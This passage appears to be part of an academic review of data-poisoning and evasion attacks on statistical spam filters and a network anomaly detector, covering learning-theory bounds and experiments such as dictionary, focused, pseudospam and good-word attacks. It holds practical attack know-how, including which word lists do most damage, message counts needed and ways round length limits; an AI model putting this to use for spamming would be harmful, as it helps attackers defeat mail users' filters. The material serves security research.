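Rehearsals may still be useful even when the guarantees are poor. A TV near 1 means only that a statistician with a million words from each source can easily tell them apart. The filter, however, reduces its training set to a table of counts. Two training sets can have no message in common and still give most words nearly the same scores, in which case an attack that works on one will probably work on the other. Showing this rigorously requires a distance that ignores differences the filter doesn't use.

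### Measuring distance with a classifier

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) study when a classifier trained on data from one source can be expected to do well on data from another. They use the classifiers themselves to measure the distance between the two sources. In the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri credits earlier versions of the idea to Devroye and colleagues (1996) and Kifer and colleagues (2004).

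Total variation takes the largest difference over all possible events. The classifier-based divergence takes it only over events that some classifier in a chosen family, *H*, could pick out:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = 2 · max over *h* in *H* of | *P*(*h* flags the message) − *Q*(*h* flags the message) |

The factor of 2 is a convention that makes the divergence range from 0 to 2. If *H* contained every possible classifier, the divergence would be twice the total variation distance (TV). With a smaller set of classifiers, it can be much lower.

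A researcher can estimate this divergence by mixing messages from both corpora and training a classifier from *H* to tell which corpus each came from. The divergence ranges from close to 0, when the best classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it is always right. The estimate doesn't require spam or ham labels. It does require messages from both corpora, so researchers and defenders can use it, but not an attacker who can't read the victim's mail.

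The main result bounds the error that a classifier makes on the new source. Translated to email, with the surrogate corpus as the old source and the victim's mail as the new one, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads:

error on victim's mail ≤ error on surrogate mail + ½ *d*′ + λ

The divergence *d*′ has the same form as *d*, but its events are disagreements, in which one classifier from *H* flags a message and another doesn't. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any classifier in *H* achieves across the two corpora. If a surrogate classifier is wrong on 2% of the surrogate mail, half of *d*′ is 0.05, and λ is 0.03, then the classifier is wrong on at most 10% of the victim's mail.

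No divergence computed from unlabeled messages can replace λ, because people disagree about what spam is. Two people may receive the same mail, including a wine merchant's weekly offer that one considers ham and the other considers spam. The divergence between their messages is then zero, but a classifier trained on the first person's labels will still misclassify the offer for the second.

An attacker cares about how often the surrogate classifier and the target filter agree, whether or not either is right. The same reasoning bounds their disagreement more directly. If both belong to *H* and they disagree on 3% of surrogate messages, the share of the victim's messages on which they disagree is at most 3% plus half of *d*′. The term λ disappears because the comparison doesn't depend on people's opinions about which messages are spam.

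Neither bound covers an actual attack. Both apply to messages drawn from the surrogate corpus or the victim's mail, but an evader writes messages that come from neither and that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Two classifiers that agree on 99% of ordinary mail may well disagree on those messages. A poisoning attack changes the filter itself, and each bound applies only to a given pair of classifiers, so it can't be used to predict how the target filter will behave after training on 101 copies of a dictionary.

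The choice of *H* also matters a great deal. Linear classifiers are a common choice for text. They give each word a weight and flag a message if the weights of its words add up to at least some threshold. Suppose one gives a weight of 1 to every word missing from the surrogate and 0 to all others, with a threshold of 1, so it flags any message containing at least one missing word. It flags 99.4% of the victim's 100-word messages and none of the surrogate's. The divergence for linear classifiers over the full vocabulary is therefore as close to its maximum as TV was. A family that can use only a few hundred common words avoids this problem, but it can't represent a filter like SpamBayes, which draws much of its evidence from rare words.

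### What theory allows an attacker who never sees the data

The distances above compare the attacker's text with the victim's. Learning theorists have mostly asked instead how much harm any attacker can do to any learner by controlling a given share of its training data. The best-known answer, from 1993, applies to an attacker who knows everything.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner that asks for examples of two classes, such as ham and spam. Each time, with a fixed probability, an adversary may replace the genuine example with anything at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distributions of both classes and the current state of the learner. The learner wants its error on each class to be below some target ε, whatever the distributions are. Kearns and Li prove that this is possible only if the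 adversary's share is below

ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of 10% error, the limit is one example in eleven, or about 9%. This limit applies to every learning algorithm, no matter how slow it is or how many examples it uses.

An example with four messages, A, B, C and D, and a target of 10% shows how the proof works. There are two possible rules for labeling the messages. Both label B as ham and D as spam, but the first labels A as ham and C as spam, while the second swaps those two labels. B makes up 90% of genuine ham, and D makes up 90% of genuine spam. The remaining 10% of each is whichever of A and C has that label under the rule.

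Now the adversary replaces one example in eleven. Under the first rule, it puts C among the ham and A among the spam. Under the second, it puts A among the ham and C among the spam. Either way, the learner receives ham examples that are 9/11 B, 1/11 A and 1/11 C, and spam examples that are 9/11 D, 1/11 A and 1/11 C, so it cannot tell which rule applies. Whatever it decides about A and C, it will misclassify 10% of the ham or 10% of the spam under at least one of the rules.

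If the adversary controls 1% of the training data, the same formula gives a minimum error of only about 1%. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can come fairly close to this limit if it has enough examples and chooses the rule that contradicts the fewest of them. It then meets the target error ε as long as the adversary's share is below a quarter of ε. In principle, a filter with 1% malicious training data could therefore keep its error to a little over 4%, provided that one of the rules it can choose from is correct. SpamBayes became close to useless with the same share, so most of the damage came from how it learns. A better learner could have avoided that damage, although finding the rule that contradicts the fewest examples can take an impractical amount of computing.

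Kearns and Li's limit has held up. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the error of any learner in several models with an adversary. Random labeling mistakes are much less harmful, and many efficient learners can reach high accuracy despite them at any error rate below one half.

The theorem is difficult to apply to a spammer with a surrogate corpus for two reasons. The adversary in the proof must know which rule is true to choose between inserting A and inserting C, and the spammer doesn't know this. The adversary also corrupts both classes, whereas a spammer's mail enters training only as spam, so the ham examples stay genuine. In the example with four messages, the learner could identify the true rule from the ham alone, because A appears there under one rule and C under the other.

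In *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016), Beatson, Wang and Liu study an attacker whose knowledge is much closer to a spammer's. This "blind" attacker knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one, and does not know the training set, the exact distribution behind it or the learning algorithm. They object to the usual assumption that the attacker knows the distribution, because an attacker without inside access would have to solve the same estimation problem as the learner. A spammer with a surrogate corpus attempts that estimation using different data from the learner's.

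Beatson and colleagues model each training item as genuine with probability α and as coming from the attacker with probability 1 − α. They assume that the items are independent and that the learner knows α. The learner tries to estimate one or more numbers that describe the genuine data, and Beatson and colleagues look for lower bounds on its minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve.

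KL divergence has a different job here. If two possible truths, *F*₁ and *F*₂, lead to training data with nearly the same distribution, no learner can reliably tell which is correct. The attacker therefore chooses data that bring the two poisoned distributions, *P*₁ and *P*₂, as close together as possible. In the simplest attack, the attacker's items are spread uniformly over all possible values, and the learner even knows this. The bound is then

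KL(*P*₁ ‖ *P*₂) + KL(*P*₂ ‖ *P*₁) ≤ α² / (1 − α) · TV(*F*₁, *F*₂)² · Vol

where Vol is the volume of the space of possible values. The factor α² is there because only a share α of the data differs between the two truths, and the divergence grows with the square of that difference. Dividing by 1 − α reflects the attacker's contribution, a constant background that makes differences harder to notice. In effect, a training set of *n* items is worth no more than *n* · Vol · α² / (1 − α) clean ones.

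The other main attack is for a learner who doesn't know which distribution the attacker uses. The attacker imitates genuine data, but data that would be genuine if a different truth held. With half of the training set, the attacker can make learning hopeless, since an equal mixture of *F*₁ and *F*₂ looks the same whichever of them is the real one. With less than half, the training set is worth at most *n* · (2α − 1)² / (1 − α) clean items. For 10,000 training items and a volume of 1, the two formulas give:

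| Attacker's share | Genuine items | Limit under the uniform attack | Limit under the imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 980,100 | 960,400 |
| 25% | 7,500 | 22,500 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 500 | 0 |

A bound is informative only if it is below the number of genuine items, because the learner can't gain from the attacker's data. The bound for the uniform attack is that low only when the attacker supplies more than half of the training set, and the bound for the imitation attack is that low from about 28%. At 1%, the share that ruined SpamBayes, neither bound shows that a blind attacker can do any harm. Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight, so the true harm could be larger.

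For text, the volume weakens the guarantee further. If each item is one word from a list of 100,000, the natural equivalent of volume is the number of words, and the uniform attack guarantees extra harm only if the attacker supplies more than 99.999% of the data. One could instead treat each item as a whole message. A message drawn uniformly from all possible sets of words would contain about half the dictionary, so this attack would resemble the one on SpamBayes. But there are 2 to the power of 100,000 such messages, and so large a volume makes the bound meaningless.

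The dictionary attack does so much better than these bounds because it exploits one particular learner, SpamBayes. Beatson and colleagues measure harm to the best possible learner, which is given α and may also be given the attacker's whole strategy. Such a learner would discount a hundred copies of a dictionary because they look nothing like genuine mail, whereas SpamBayes adds them to its counts like any other spam.

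Beatson and colleagues leave for future work an "informed" attacker, who knows the true distribution but not the training set drawn from it. A spammer would be in roughly this position with a very large surrogate corpus from exactly the same distribution as the victim's mail. A spammer whose corpus is only similar knows less than the informed attacker but much more than the blind one.

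## How much damage did the dictionary and newsgroup attacks do?

Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes misclassify more than a third of a victim's legitimate mail by adding 101 messages full of newsgroup words to 10,000 training messages. An English dictionary of about the same length did roughly half as much damage. Two earlier experiments on other filters had found poisoning much less effective.

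### Common words in every spam

By 2004, spammers were padding their messages with ordinary words to get past filters. Stern, Mason and Shepherd studied how this padding affects a filter that later trains on it in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, as SpamBayes does. Their mail came from Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages.

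As poison, Stern and colleagues used words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, which they took from a website for English learners. They added 100 words to the body of each spam message and two to its subject line, so each word on the list was added to about 10% of the spam.

Precision, the share of messages labeled spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% when the classifier used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% when it used only the most informative words. Given the size of the collection, these figures imply that the share of ham the classifier blocked rose from about 3.6% to 9.8% with every word, and from about 1.2% to 3.7% with only the most informative words.

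The poisoned classifier also caught every spam message, compared with 99.6% before poisoning. The test spam contained the added words too, which made it easier to recognise.

The damage looks small for an attack that poisoned all of the training spam. One likely reason is that common words are the hardest to poison. Of the 1,000 words, 982 occur in Ling-Spam and make up 43% of all word occurrences there, so the attack covered much of the text but left out the rarer words.

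Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory and did not consider it an immediate danger. All the most active spammers would have to take part, but any who left out the extra words would get more mail through than their competitors. A filter that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly.

### Poisoning with nonsense words

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tried to make the words in spam look less like signs of spam. Filters typically score a word by how much of the training spam contains it. If an attacker sends a flood of spam messages, each containing one word that nobody has ever used, every genuine spam word then appears in a smaller share of the spam. (In the earlier example of the 101 attack messages, the scores of omitted words fell slightly for the same reason.)

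Graham-Cumming trained a naive Bayes filter on a public email collection and then ran 10,075 of his own messages through it, 3,417 of them spam. The filter retrained on each message as it arrived, using the label it had just assigned. He inserted fake messages among the real ones. Each fake had the header of a real spam and a body containing only a random eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE. He ran the test eleven times, starting with no fake messages and ending with 100 for every real spam.

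The filter caught 99.80% of the real spam with no fake messages, and just under 97% with 341,700. Graham-Cumming put the attacker's gain at 101 delivered messages, or about one for every 3,400 fake messages sent. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising ham.

An attacker needs no surrogate corpus for this, because nonsense words work equally well against every victim. But it achieves so little for the effort that few spammers would use it. Graham-Cumming also reviewed other attacks of the time and concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". Two years later, Nelson and colleagues described an attack that needed only about a hundred messages.

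### Dictionaries and newsgroup words against SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues used 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, half of them spam, as the victim's mail. They tested the filter by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the messages into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They added attack messages to the training data in amounts from 0.1% to 10%, and recorded how the filter classified the ham in the test part.

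Every attack message contained a complete word list, either the Aspell dictionary or the list of common newsgroup words. Nelson and colleagues also simulated the optimal attack, in which each message contains every possible token, to show the most damage a given number of messages can do.

Nelson's thesis and the later paper by Huang and colleagues add a shorter newsgroup list, made of the 25,000 most common words. The thesis gives these results for 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set:

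| Attack | Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | every possible token | 96% |
| Newsgroups, long list | 90,000 | 37% |
| Newsgroups, short list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell dictionary | 98,568 | 18% |

The 2008 paper gives 36% for the long newsgroup list. Nelson found similar effects with a training set of 2,000 messages, 75% of them spam, and the results varied little between test parts.

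### Does the 36% include "unsure"?

Nelson and colleagues don't say whether the 36% of ham that the filter misclassified includes messages it labeled unsure. The thesis calls its figures "overall" misclassification rates, which suggests that they do. It also reports a smaller experiment, again with 1% attack mail but with training sets of only about 1,000 messages, and there Nelson separates the labels:

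| Attack | Ham labeled ham | Ham labeled unsure | Ham labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Newsgroups | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Optimal | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

In this experiment, the optimal attack caused the filter to label 83% of ham as spam, and 95% as spam or unsure. The 95% is much closer to the 96% in the larger experiment, so the larger experiment probably counted unsure messages too. Results for the other attacks don't show clearly whether it did. For example, the larger experiment's figure for the long newsgroup list is 37%, which lies between the 24% of ham labeled spam here and the 53% labeled spam or unsure.

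At least 36% of the ham lost its ham label, and more did if that figure leaves out messages labeled unsure. That is a serious failure for a filter that, in the smaller experiment, kept about 97% of ham in the inbox before the attack.

The poisoned filter caught more spam. In the smaller experiment, the filter labeled 80% of spam correctly before the attack and 98% to 100% afterwards, depending on the word list. A dictionary attack therefore makes spam harder to deliver until the victim stops using the filter or starts searching the spam folder for lost mail.

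### A closer list or a longer one

The short newsgroup list had a quarter as many words as the Aspell dictionary but did about as much damage. Most of the dictionary's words had no effect because they never appear in the TREC corpus. Huang and colleagues say that an attacker with better information about the victim's mail can choose a smaller list that is "at least as effective", and the comparison with Aspell supports this.

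The length of the list still mattered. Cutting the newsgroup list from 90,000 words to 25,000 halved the damage, from 37% to 19%. The 65,000 less frequent words thus added about as much damage as the 25,000 most frequent, as expected from the scoring formulas. Nelson and colleagues had suggested instead that an attacker might keep only the most frequent words "without losing much effectiveness".

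The long newsgroup list also did twice as much damage as the Aspell dictionary, although it has fewer words. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the slang and common misspellings that a dictionary lacks. The word counts in the thesis are consistent with that explanation, since the newsgroup list shares about 10,500 more words with the TREC corpus than the dictionary does. The list must therefore contain at least that many words from the corpus that the dictionary lacks.

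The newsgroup list contains the most common words in a large body of text, while a dictionary includes thousands of words that hardly anyone writes. Some of the newsgroup list's advantage may therefore come from choosing common words rather than from using newsgroups as the source, and a list of the most common words in newspapers might have done nearly as well. The experiments can't separate the two effects.

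A better test would take the 90,000 most common words from each of several sources, such as newspapers, newsgroups and another company's email, measure how much of the victim's ham each list covers, and run the same attack with each one. Neither Nelson and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a comparison, so their results show that the choice of list matters a great deal, but not how much of the effect is due to the list's similarity to the victim's email.

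### How many words of one message must the attacker guess?

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 ham messages at random and tried to get each one blocked. The victim's inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker's guesses by putting each word of the target message into the attack messages with a fixed probability.

With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

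Nelson and colleagues describe these 300 messages as 16% of the 5,000 original training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the 16% is probably a slip. They varied the size of the attack in steps of 2%, so they could have run it at either 6% or 16%. If they ran it at 16%, they sent 800 messages, and the attack was considerably less efficient than the paper suggests.

They also varied the number of attack messages, with the attacker guessing half of the target's words. With 100 messages, or 2% of the inbox, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson later repeated the experiment with 101 attack messages and an inbox of 10,000, so the attacker controlled half as large a share of the training data. This time the filter labeled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

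Nelson attributes the difference to two changes in the method. In the later experiment, the attacker knew exactly half of each target's tokens instead of a number that varied by chance, and every target had more than 100 tokens. The first change can't matter much for long messages. If an attacker has an even chance of guessing each of 100 tokens, the number guessed will nearly always be between 40 and 60. Target length probably mattered more, since a long message gives the attacker more tokens to poison. The earlier 32% may also leave out targets labeled unsure, which would exaggerate the gap.

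The thesis has one more set of results, from 35 focused attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack mail again making up 1%:

| Share of the target's tokens known | Target labeled ham | Target labeled unsure | Target labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows 30% of a message's tokens can usually keep it from being labeled ham, but can rarely get it labeled spam. Whether this hides the message depends on what the victim does with messages labeled unsure. If they stay in the inbox, a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid needs to know most of the bid's wording.

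These results also help explain why the dictionary attacks did less damage than their size would suggest. In inboxes of the same size, with the same share of attack mail, the victim lost 53% of ham to the newsgroup list, while 70% of target messages lost their ham label to a focused attack that used 30% of each target's tokens. Yet the newsgroup list very probably contains more than 30% of the words in a typical message, since fewer than a thousand common words made up 43% of the text in Ling-Spam.

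The difference probably arises because the two attackers know different words. A random 30% of a message's tokens includes some of its names, project titles and other rare words. A newsgroup list includes nearly all of the common words but misses many of the rare ones. (Some of the difference may come from the targets, if Nelson again chose only long messages.) An attacker would therefore gain more from a source that shares the victim's unusual words than from one that matches the frequencies of the common ones.

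### When the victim files attack mail as ham

In the dictionary and focused attacks, the filter trains on the attacker's emails as spam. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added an attack that gets spam into the inbox. The thesis calls this attack pseudospam and describes it in detail. The attacker sends messages with the headers of a planned spam campaign but harmless text, which could come from newspaper articles, books or a collection of legitimate email. If the victim labels these messages as ham, the filter learns to treat the headers as a sign of legitimate email.

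Nelson built the attack messages from the text of ham in the TREC corpus and the header of a spam message. SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of the spam with that header as spam before the attack, and more than 80% when the attack messages made up about 1% of the training set. The text hardly needs to resemble the victim's own mail, as long as the victim believes the message isn't spam.

The attack is much weaker if the victim recognizes the attack messages as spam. When Nelson trained the filter with the same messages labeled as spam, the share of ordinary spam it mislabeled rose only to about 15%.

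### Is 1% of the messages really a small attack?

Nelson and colleagues point out that counting messages understates the attack's size, because each attack message is very long. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the long newsgroup list added 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail contained, and the Aspell dictionary added 7 times as many. Nelson gives a figure of 1.8 times for the short newsgroup list.

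These figures imply that an ordinary message in the training set had about 287 tokens, so one copy of the dictionary was as long as about 340 ordinary messages. At the 1% level, the attacker supplied about 78% of the training set's tokens with Aspell, 76% with the long newsgroup list and 47% with the short one.

The amount of text doesn't explain the damage, because each poisoned word counts only once per message. One objection to the attacks is that such long emails would be easy to spot. Nelson and colleagues reply that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens. That may be true for a person scrolling through a mailbox, but a program can check the length of every message.

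In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) also wondered how large the attack messages had to be. He suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message and thought it might be worth adding the defence that Nelson and colleagues had proposed. He was familiar with this research, having worked with Stern on the 2004 experiment.

A limit on length would raise the attacker's costs without stopping the attack. Nelson found that fewer than 1% of ham messages in the TREC corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, although real mail may be longer because the corpus lacks many of the original attachments. Suppose the filter learned from at most 5,000 tokens per message. An attacker who split the list, so that each word still appeared in 101 messages, would then need:

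| List | Messages needed | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, short list | 505 | 5% |
| Newsgroups, long list | 1,818 | 15% |
| Aspell dictionary | 2,020 | 17% |

A well-chosen list helps an attacker more under such a limit than it did in the original experiments. The dictionary does about the same damage as the short newsgroup list but requires four times as many messages.

### Did spammers use these attacks?

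Mason wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use this kind of attack in the four years since the 2004 experiment. Nelson thought some might have. His thesis reproduces four messages his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which consist of unrelated words (one begins "commodious delouse corpsman") and advertise nothing.

Nelson calls this strong evidence that some of the mail may have been an attack, though he adds that nobody had seen such mail on the scale needed to poison a large commercial filter. The evidence seems weaker than he suggests, because the messages contain a few dozen words each, while his own attack messages contained at least 25,000. If each message had 50 rare words, a spammer would need 2,000 messages to put each of 10,000 rare words into ten messages. The messages could also be failed attempts to evade filters, or tests of whether an address works.

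### One corpus and one filter

All the SpamBayes results come from the same research group and use mail from the TREC corpus. Nelson varied the size of the training set and the proportion of spam, but not the source of the mail. The vocabulary of the Enron staff whose mail is in the corpus may be easier or harder to guess than that of a hospital or a family. Stern and colleagues used other mail and also found that added words led to more blocked ham, but they used a different classifier and a much shorter word list, so their experiment can't confirm the size of the effect.

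Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work on BogoFilter and on the learning component of SpamAssassin, two other free filters that use similar methods, though perhaps to a different degree. They didn't test either. SpamAssassin also relies on hand-written rules, which an attacker can't change by poisoning the training data.

The newsgroup experiment was in one respect more realistic than many later studies of attackers with limited knowledge, because the attacker's data did not come from the same distribution as the victim's mail. The newsgroup posts date from 2005 to 2007, several years after Enron collapsed, and were written by different people for a different purpose. The focused attack was less realistic, because Nelson and colleagues took the attacker's "guesses" from the target message itself. A real contractor would guess some words wrong, and would probably find a standard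 phrase easier to guess than a name or a price.

### What knowledge was worth in a study of network traffic

In *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), several of the same researchers measured more directly how much knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked a detector of unusual traffic on a large computer network. The detector learns the normal patterns from a week of traffic and raises an alarm when later traffic departs too far from them. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most.

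The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The uninformed attacker adds chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker sees the traffic where the chaff enters the network and adds more chaff when that traffic is heavy. The globally informed attacker sees the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which is impossible in practice but gives a rough upper limit on how much knowledge could help an attacker.

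To test them, the researchers used traffic from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 144 routes. They trained the detector on one week and simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute interval of the next. Nelson's thesis gives the results for chaff that raised average traffic by 10%:

| Attacker | Floods that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| No poisoning | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 28% |
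| Globally informed | 38% |

The uninformed attacker did worse than the other two, though the thesis shows this only in a graph. The locally informed attacker, who watched a single point in the network, got about 70% of the improvement that complete knowledge brought.

Most of the gap between the globally and locally informed attackers comes from their difference in knowledge, although the globally informed attacker could also add chaff anywhere in the network. When Nelson worked out this attacker's best strategy, using some simplifying assumptions, that strategy added chaff only on the route of the planned flood, which the locally informed attacker could do too.

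Partial knowledge seems to have helped the attacker more here than in the spam experiments, where the newsgroup list reached 37% and the optimal attack 96%. But the two comparisons measure different things. The locally informed attacker watched some of the victim's real traffic, which is more like reading part of the victim's mail than collecting newsgroup posts. The optimal attack on SpamBayes requires messages of unlimited length but no knowledge of the victim.

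Detailed knowledge also helped the attacker less against a different detector. When the researchers replaced the original detector with one less sensitive to extreme values, about half as many floods escaped detection at any level of chaff. The globally informed strategy had worked best against the original detector, but it was now the least effective of the three because the attacker had designed it around how that detector learned.

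## Can public word lists get spam past a filter without poisoning it?

A spammer can also use a word list without altering the filter's training. In a good-word attack, the spammer adds harmless words to a spam message until its total score falls below the filter's threshold. Because the filter's word scores are already set, the spammer needs words that count as evidence of ham. Words that merely appear in the victim's mail may not help.

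### Which words lower a message's score

A naive Bayes filter is a linear classifier, so it adds up the weights of a message's words. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's share of spam to its share of ham. A word that is more common in ham than in spam therefore has a negative weight and lowers the total.

Take the victim whose legitimate mail contains only four different words, and suppose the victim's spam consists of the same words in other proportions:

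| Word | Share of ham | Share of spam | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| invoice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| delivery | 0.15 | 0.595 | +1.38 |
| Lindqvist | 0.05 | 0.005 | −2.30 |

If the threshold is 0 and a spam message scores 3.5, adding "meeting" and "Lindqvist" lowers the score to −0.41 and the message gets through. Adding "invoice" changes nothing, because the word is equally common in spam and ham, and adding "delivery" raises the score. Adding all four words lowers the score only to 0.97, so the filter still blocks the message.

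A poisoner could safely send all four, so coverage matters a great deal for poisoning. To evade a filter, the spammer needs coverage but also has to know how common each word is in the victim's spam.

KL divergence makes this precise. If a spammer pads a message with words drawn at random from a source *Q*, and the filter adds a word's weight each time the word occurs, each added word changes the score on average by

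KL(*Q* ‖ ham) − KL(*Q* ‖ spam)

So the padding helps only if its source is closer to the victim's ham than to the victim's spam. In the four-word example, the newsgroup posts have a divergence of 0.01 from the ham and 0.57 from the spam, so each random word lowers the score by 0.56. The list of four equally likely words has divergences of 0.31 from the ham and 0.94 from the spam, so each random word lowers the score by 0.63. The list is about thirty times as far from the ham as the newsgroup posts, but its words lower the score slightly more because it is also farther from the spam.

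Adding words that are more common in ham than in spam works better than adding words at random. To rank words this way, the spammer needs a surrogate corpus for ham and another for spam. Errors in the two surrogates can cancel, so if a word is twice as common in each surrogate as in the victim's corresponding mail, its estimated weight is still right.

### Random words and common words

At a 2004 conference, Graham-Cumming described attacks on POPFile, a free filter from his own project. He padded a short spam message with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through.

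Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had more success with one of the two filters they attacked. They trained the free filters SpamBayes and CRM114 on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public archives. Then they added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions of each length. The words came from either a dictionary or a list of common English words with some spammy ones removed.

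CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes labeled 94% of the messages with 100 common words as ham, and 86% of those with 400 dictionary words, so common words were about four times as effective per word. With 50 common words, it labeled 98% of the messages as unsure and none as ham. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get a message past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past.

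To test whether SpamBayes did badly because it had never seen the advertisement, the researchers trained it on the unpadded original and tested it again. It still labeled about 74% of the messages padded with 100 common words as ham.

CRM114 probably resisted the attack because it uses sequences of words as well as single words, and common words in random order rarely form a sequence that occurs in real mail. Its spam score rose as Wittel and Wu added more common words, so they suspected that some of the random sequences resembled ones the filter had learned to associate with spam.

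### The developers' doubts

The SpamBayes result surprised the filter's developers, who discussed it on their mailing list. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, thought that 3,000 ham messages from a public archive would contain many more common words than one person's mail. He also expected common words to become neutral or even count as signs of spam once enough spammers used them as padding.

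Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his own SpamBayes database. Some were very spammy: "market" had appeared in 72 spam messages and 11 ham messages. Leaving aside words in subject lines, only seven of them had appeared in more ham than spam. (SpamBayes compares shares rather than totals, so the number it would treat as hammy could be different.)

Meyer (2004) had four objections to Wittel and Wu's test. They seemed to have trained SpamBayes on everything, which he thought unwise for this type of spam. Their ham and spam came from a mixture of collections, their test message had almost no headers, and they had edited the list of common words in the attacker's favor. The mixture matters because a filter can learn to tell two archives apart instead of ham from spam.

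Meyer then repeated the experiment with common words, first with public archives like theirs and then with his own mail. The table gives the number of messages out of 1,000 that SpamBayes labeled ham, for training on everything:

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, dictionary words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, common words, public archives | Meyer, common words, his own mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
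| 50 | 0 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 781 | 0 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 986 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 975 | 0 |

With his own mail, SpamBayes labeled no message of any length as ham with any of the three training methods. The padding still had some effect. After training on everything, SpamBayes labeled 827 of the messages with 400 added words as unsure. With the other two methods, it labeled more than 900 of them as spam, and very long padding worked less well than moderate padding.

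Meyer used the same test message both times, so the difference must come from the training mail, not the message's missing headers. But he changed two things about the training mail at once. His own ham and spam came from one mailbox and reflected one person's correspondence, and either could have protected him. In both cases, the published result applies more to filters trained on public archives than to an individual's own filter.

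### Words that are common in text but rare in spam

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied filters that many people share. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (maxent, also known as logistic regression) on 500,000 messages labeled by volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. Like naive Bayes, maxent has weights and a threshold, but it sets the weights to predict the training labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek tested both filters on mail that other users received in the following week.

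The researchers measured an attack by how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate email, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labeling mistakes.

They compared three ways of choosing words without any feedback from the filter. The first and simplest was to pick words at random from a dictionary of about 23,000. The second was to take the most frequent words in each of four public corpora: Reuters news articles from 1987, written English and spoken English (both from the British National Corpus), and Usenet posts from 1992. The third was to rank the words in each corpus by how much more frequent they were there than in a public archive of spam from April 2004.

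Random dictionary words made spam look more like spam to both filters. Lowd and Meek's explanation is the one Pitt had suggested for common words. Many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so an obscure word was more likely to have appeared in spam than in ham. The other two methods worked, and these are the numbers of words needed:

| Corpus | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maxent | Frequent but rare in spam, naive Bayes | Frequent but rare in spam, maxent |
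|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Comparing each corpus with spam made its words two to fourteen times as effective. The surrogate ham stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the surrogate spam, which any spammer can get for free. With the best corpus for each filter, fewer than 150 words were enough.

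These figures are projections from the typical weight of a word on each list, and some exceed the number of words on the list. The lists also left out proper names and anything else not in the dictionary. A spammer who could add the names of the victim's colleagues would probably need far fewer words, though no single name would help much against a filter shared by millions of users.

### Does the closest source supply the best words?

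Of the four corpora, Usenet posts look most like email, and Reuters articles from 1987 look least like it. The results for frequent words partly fit this. Usenet was the best source against both filters, but Reuters did better than spoken English against naive Bayes.

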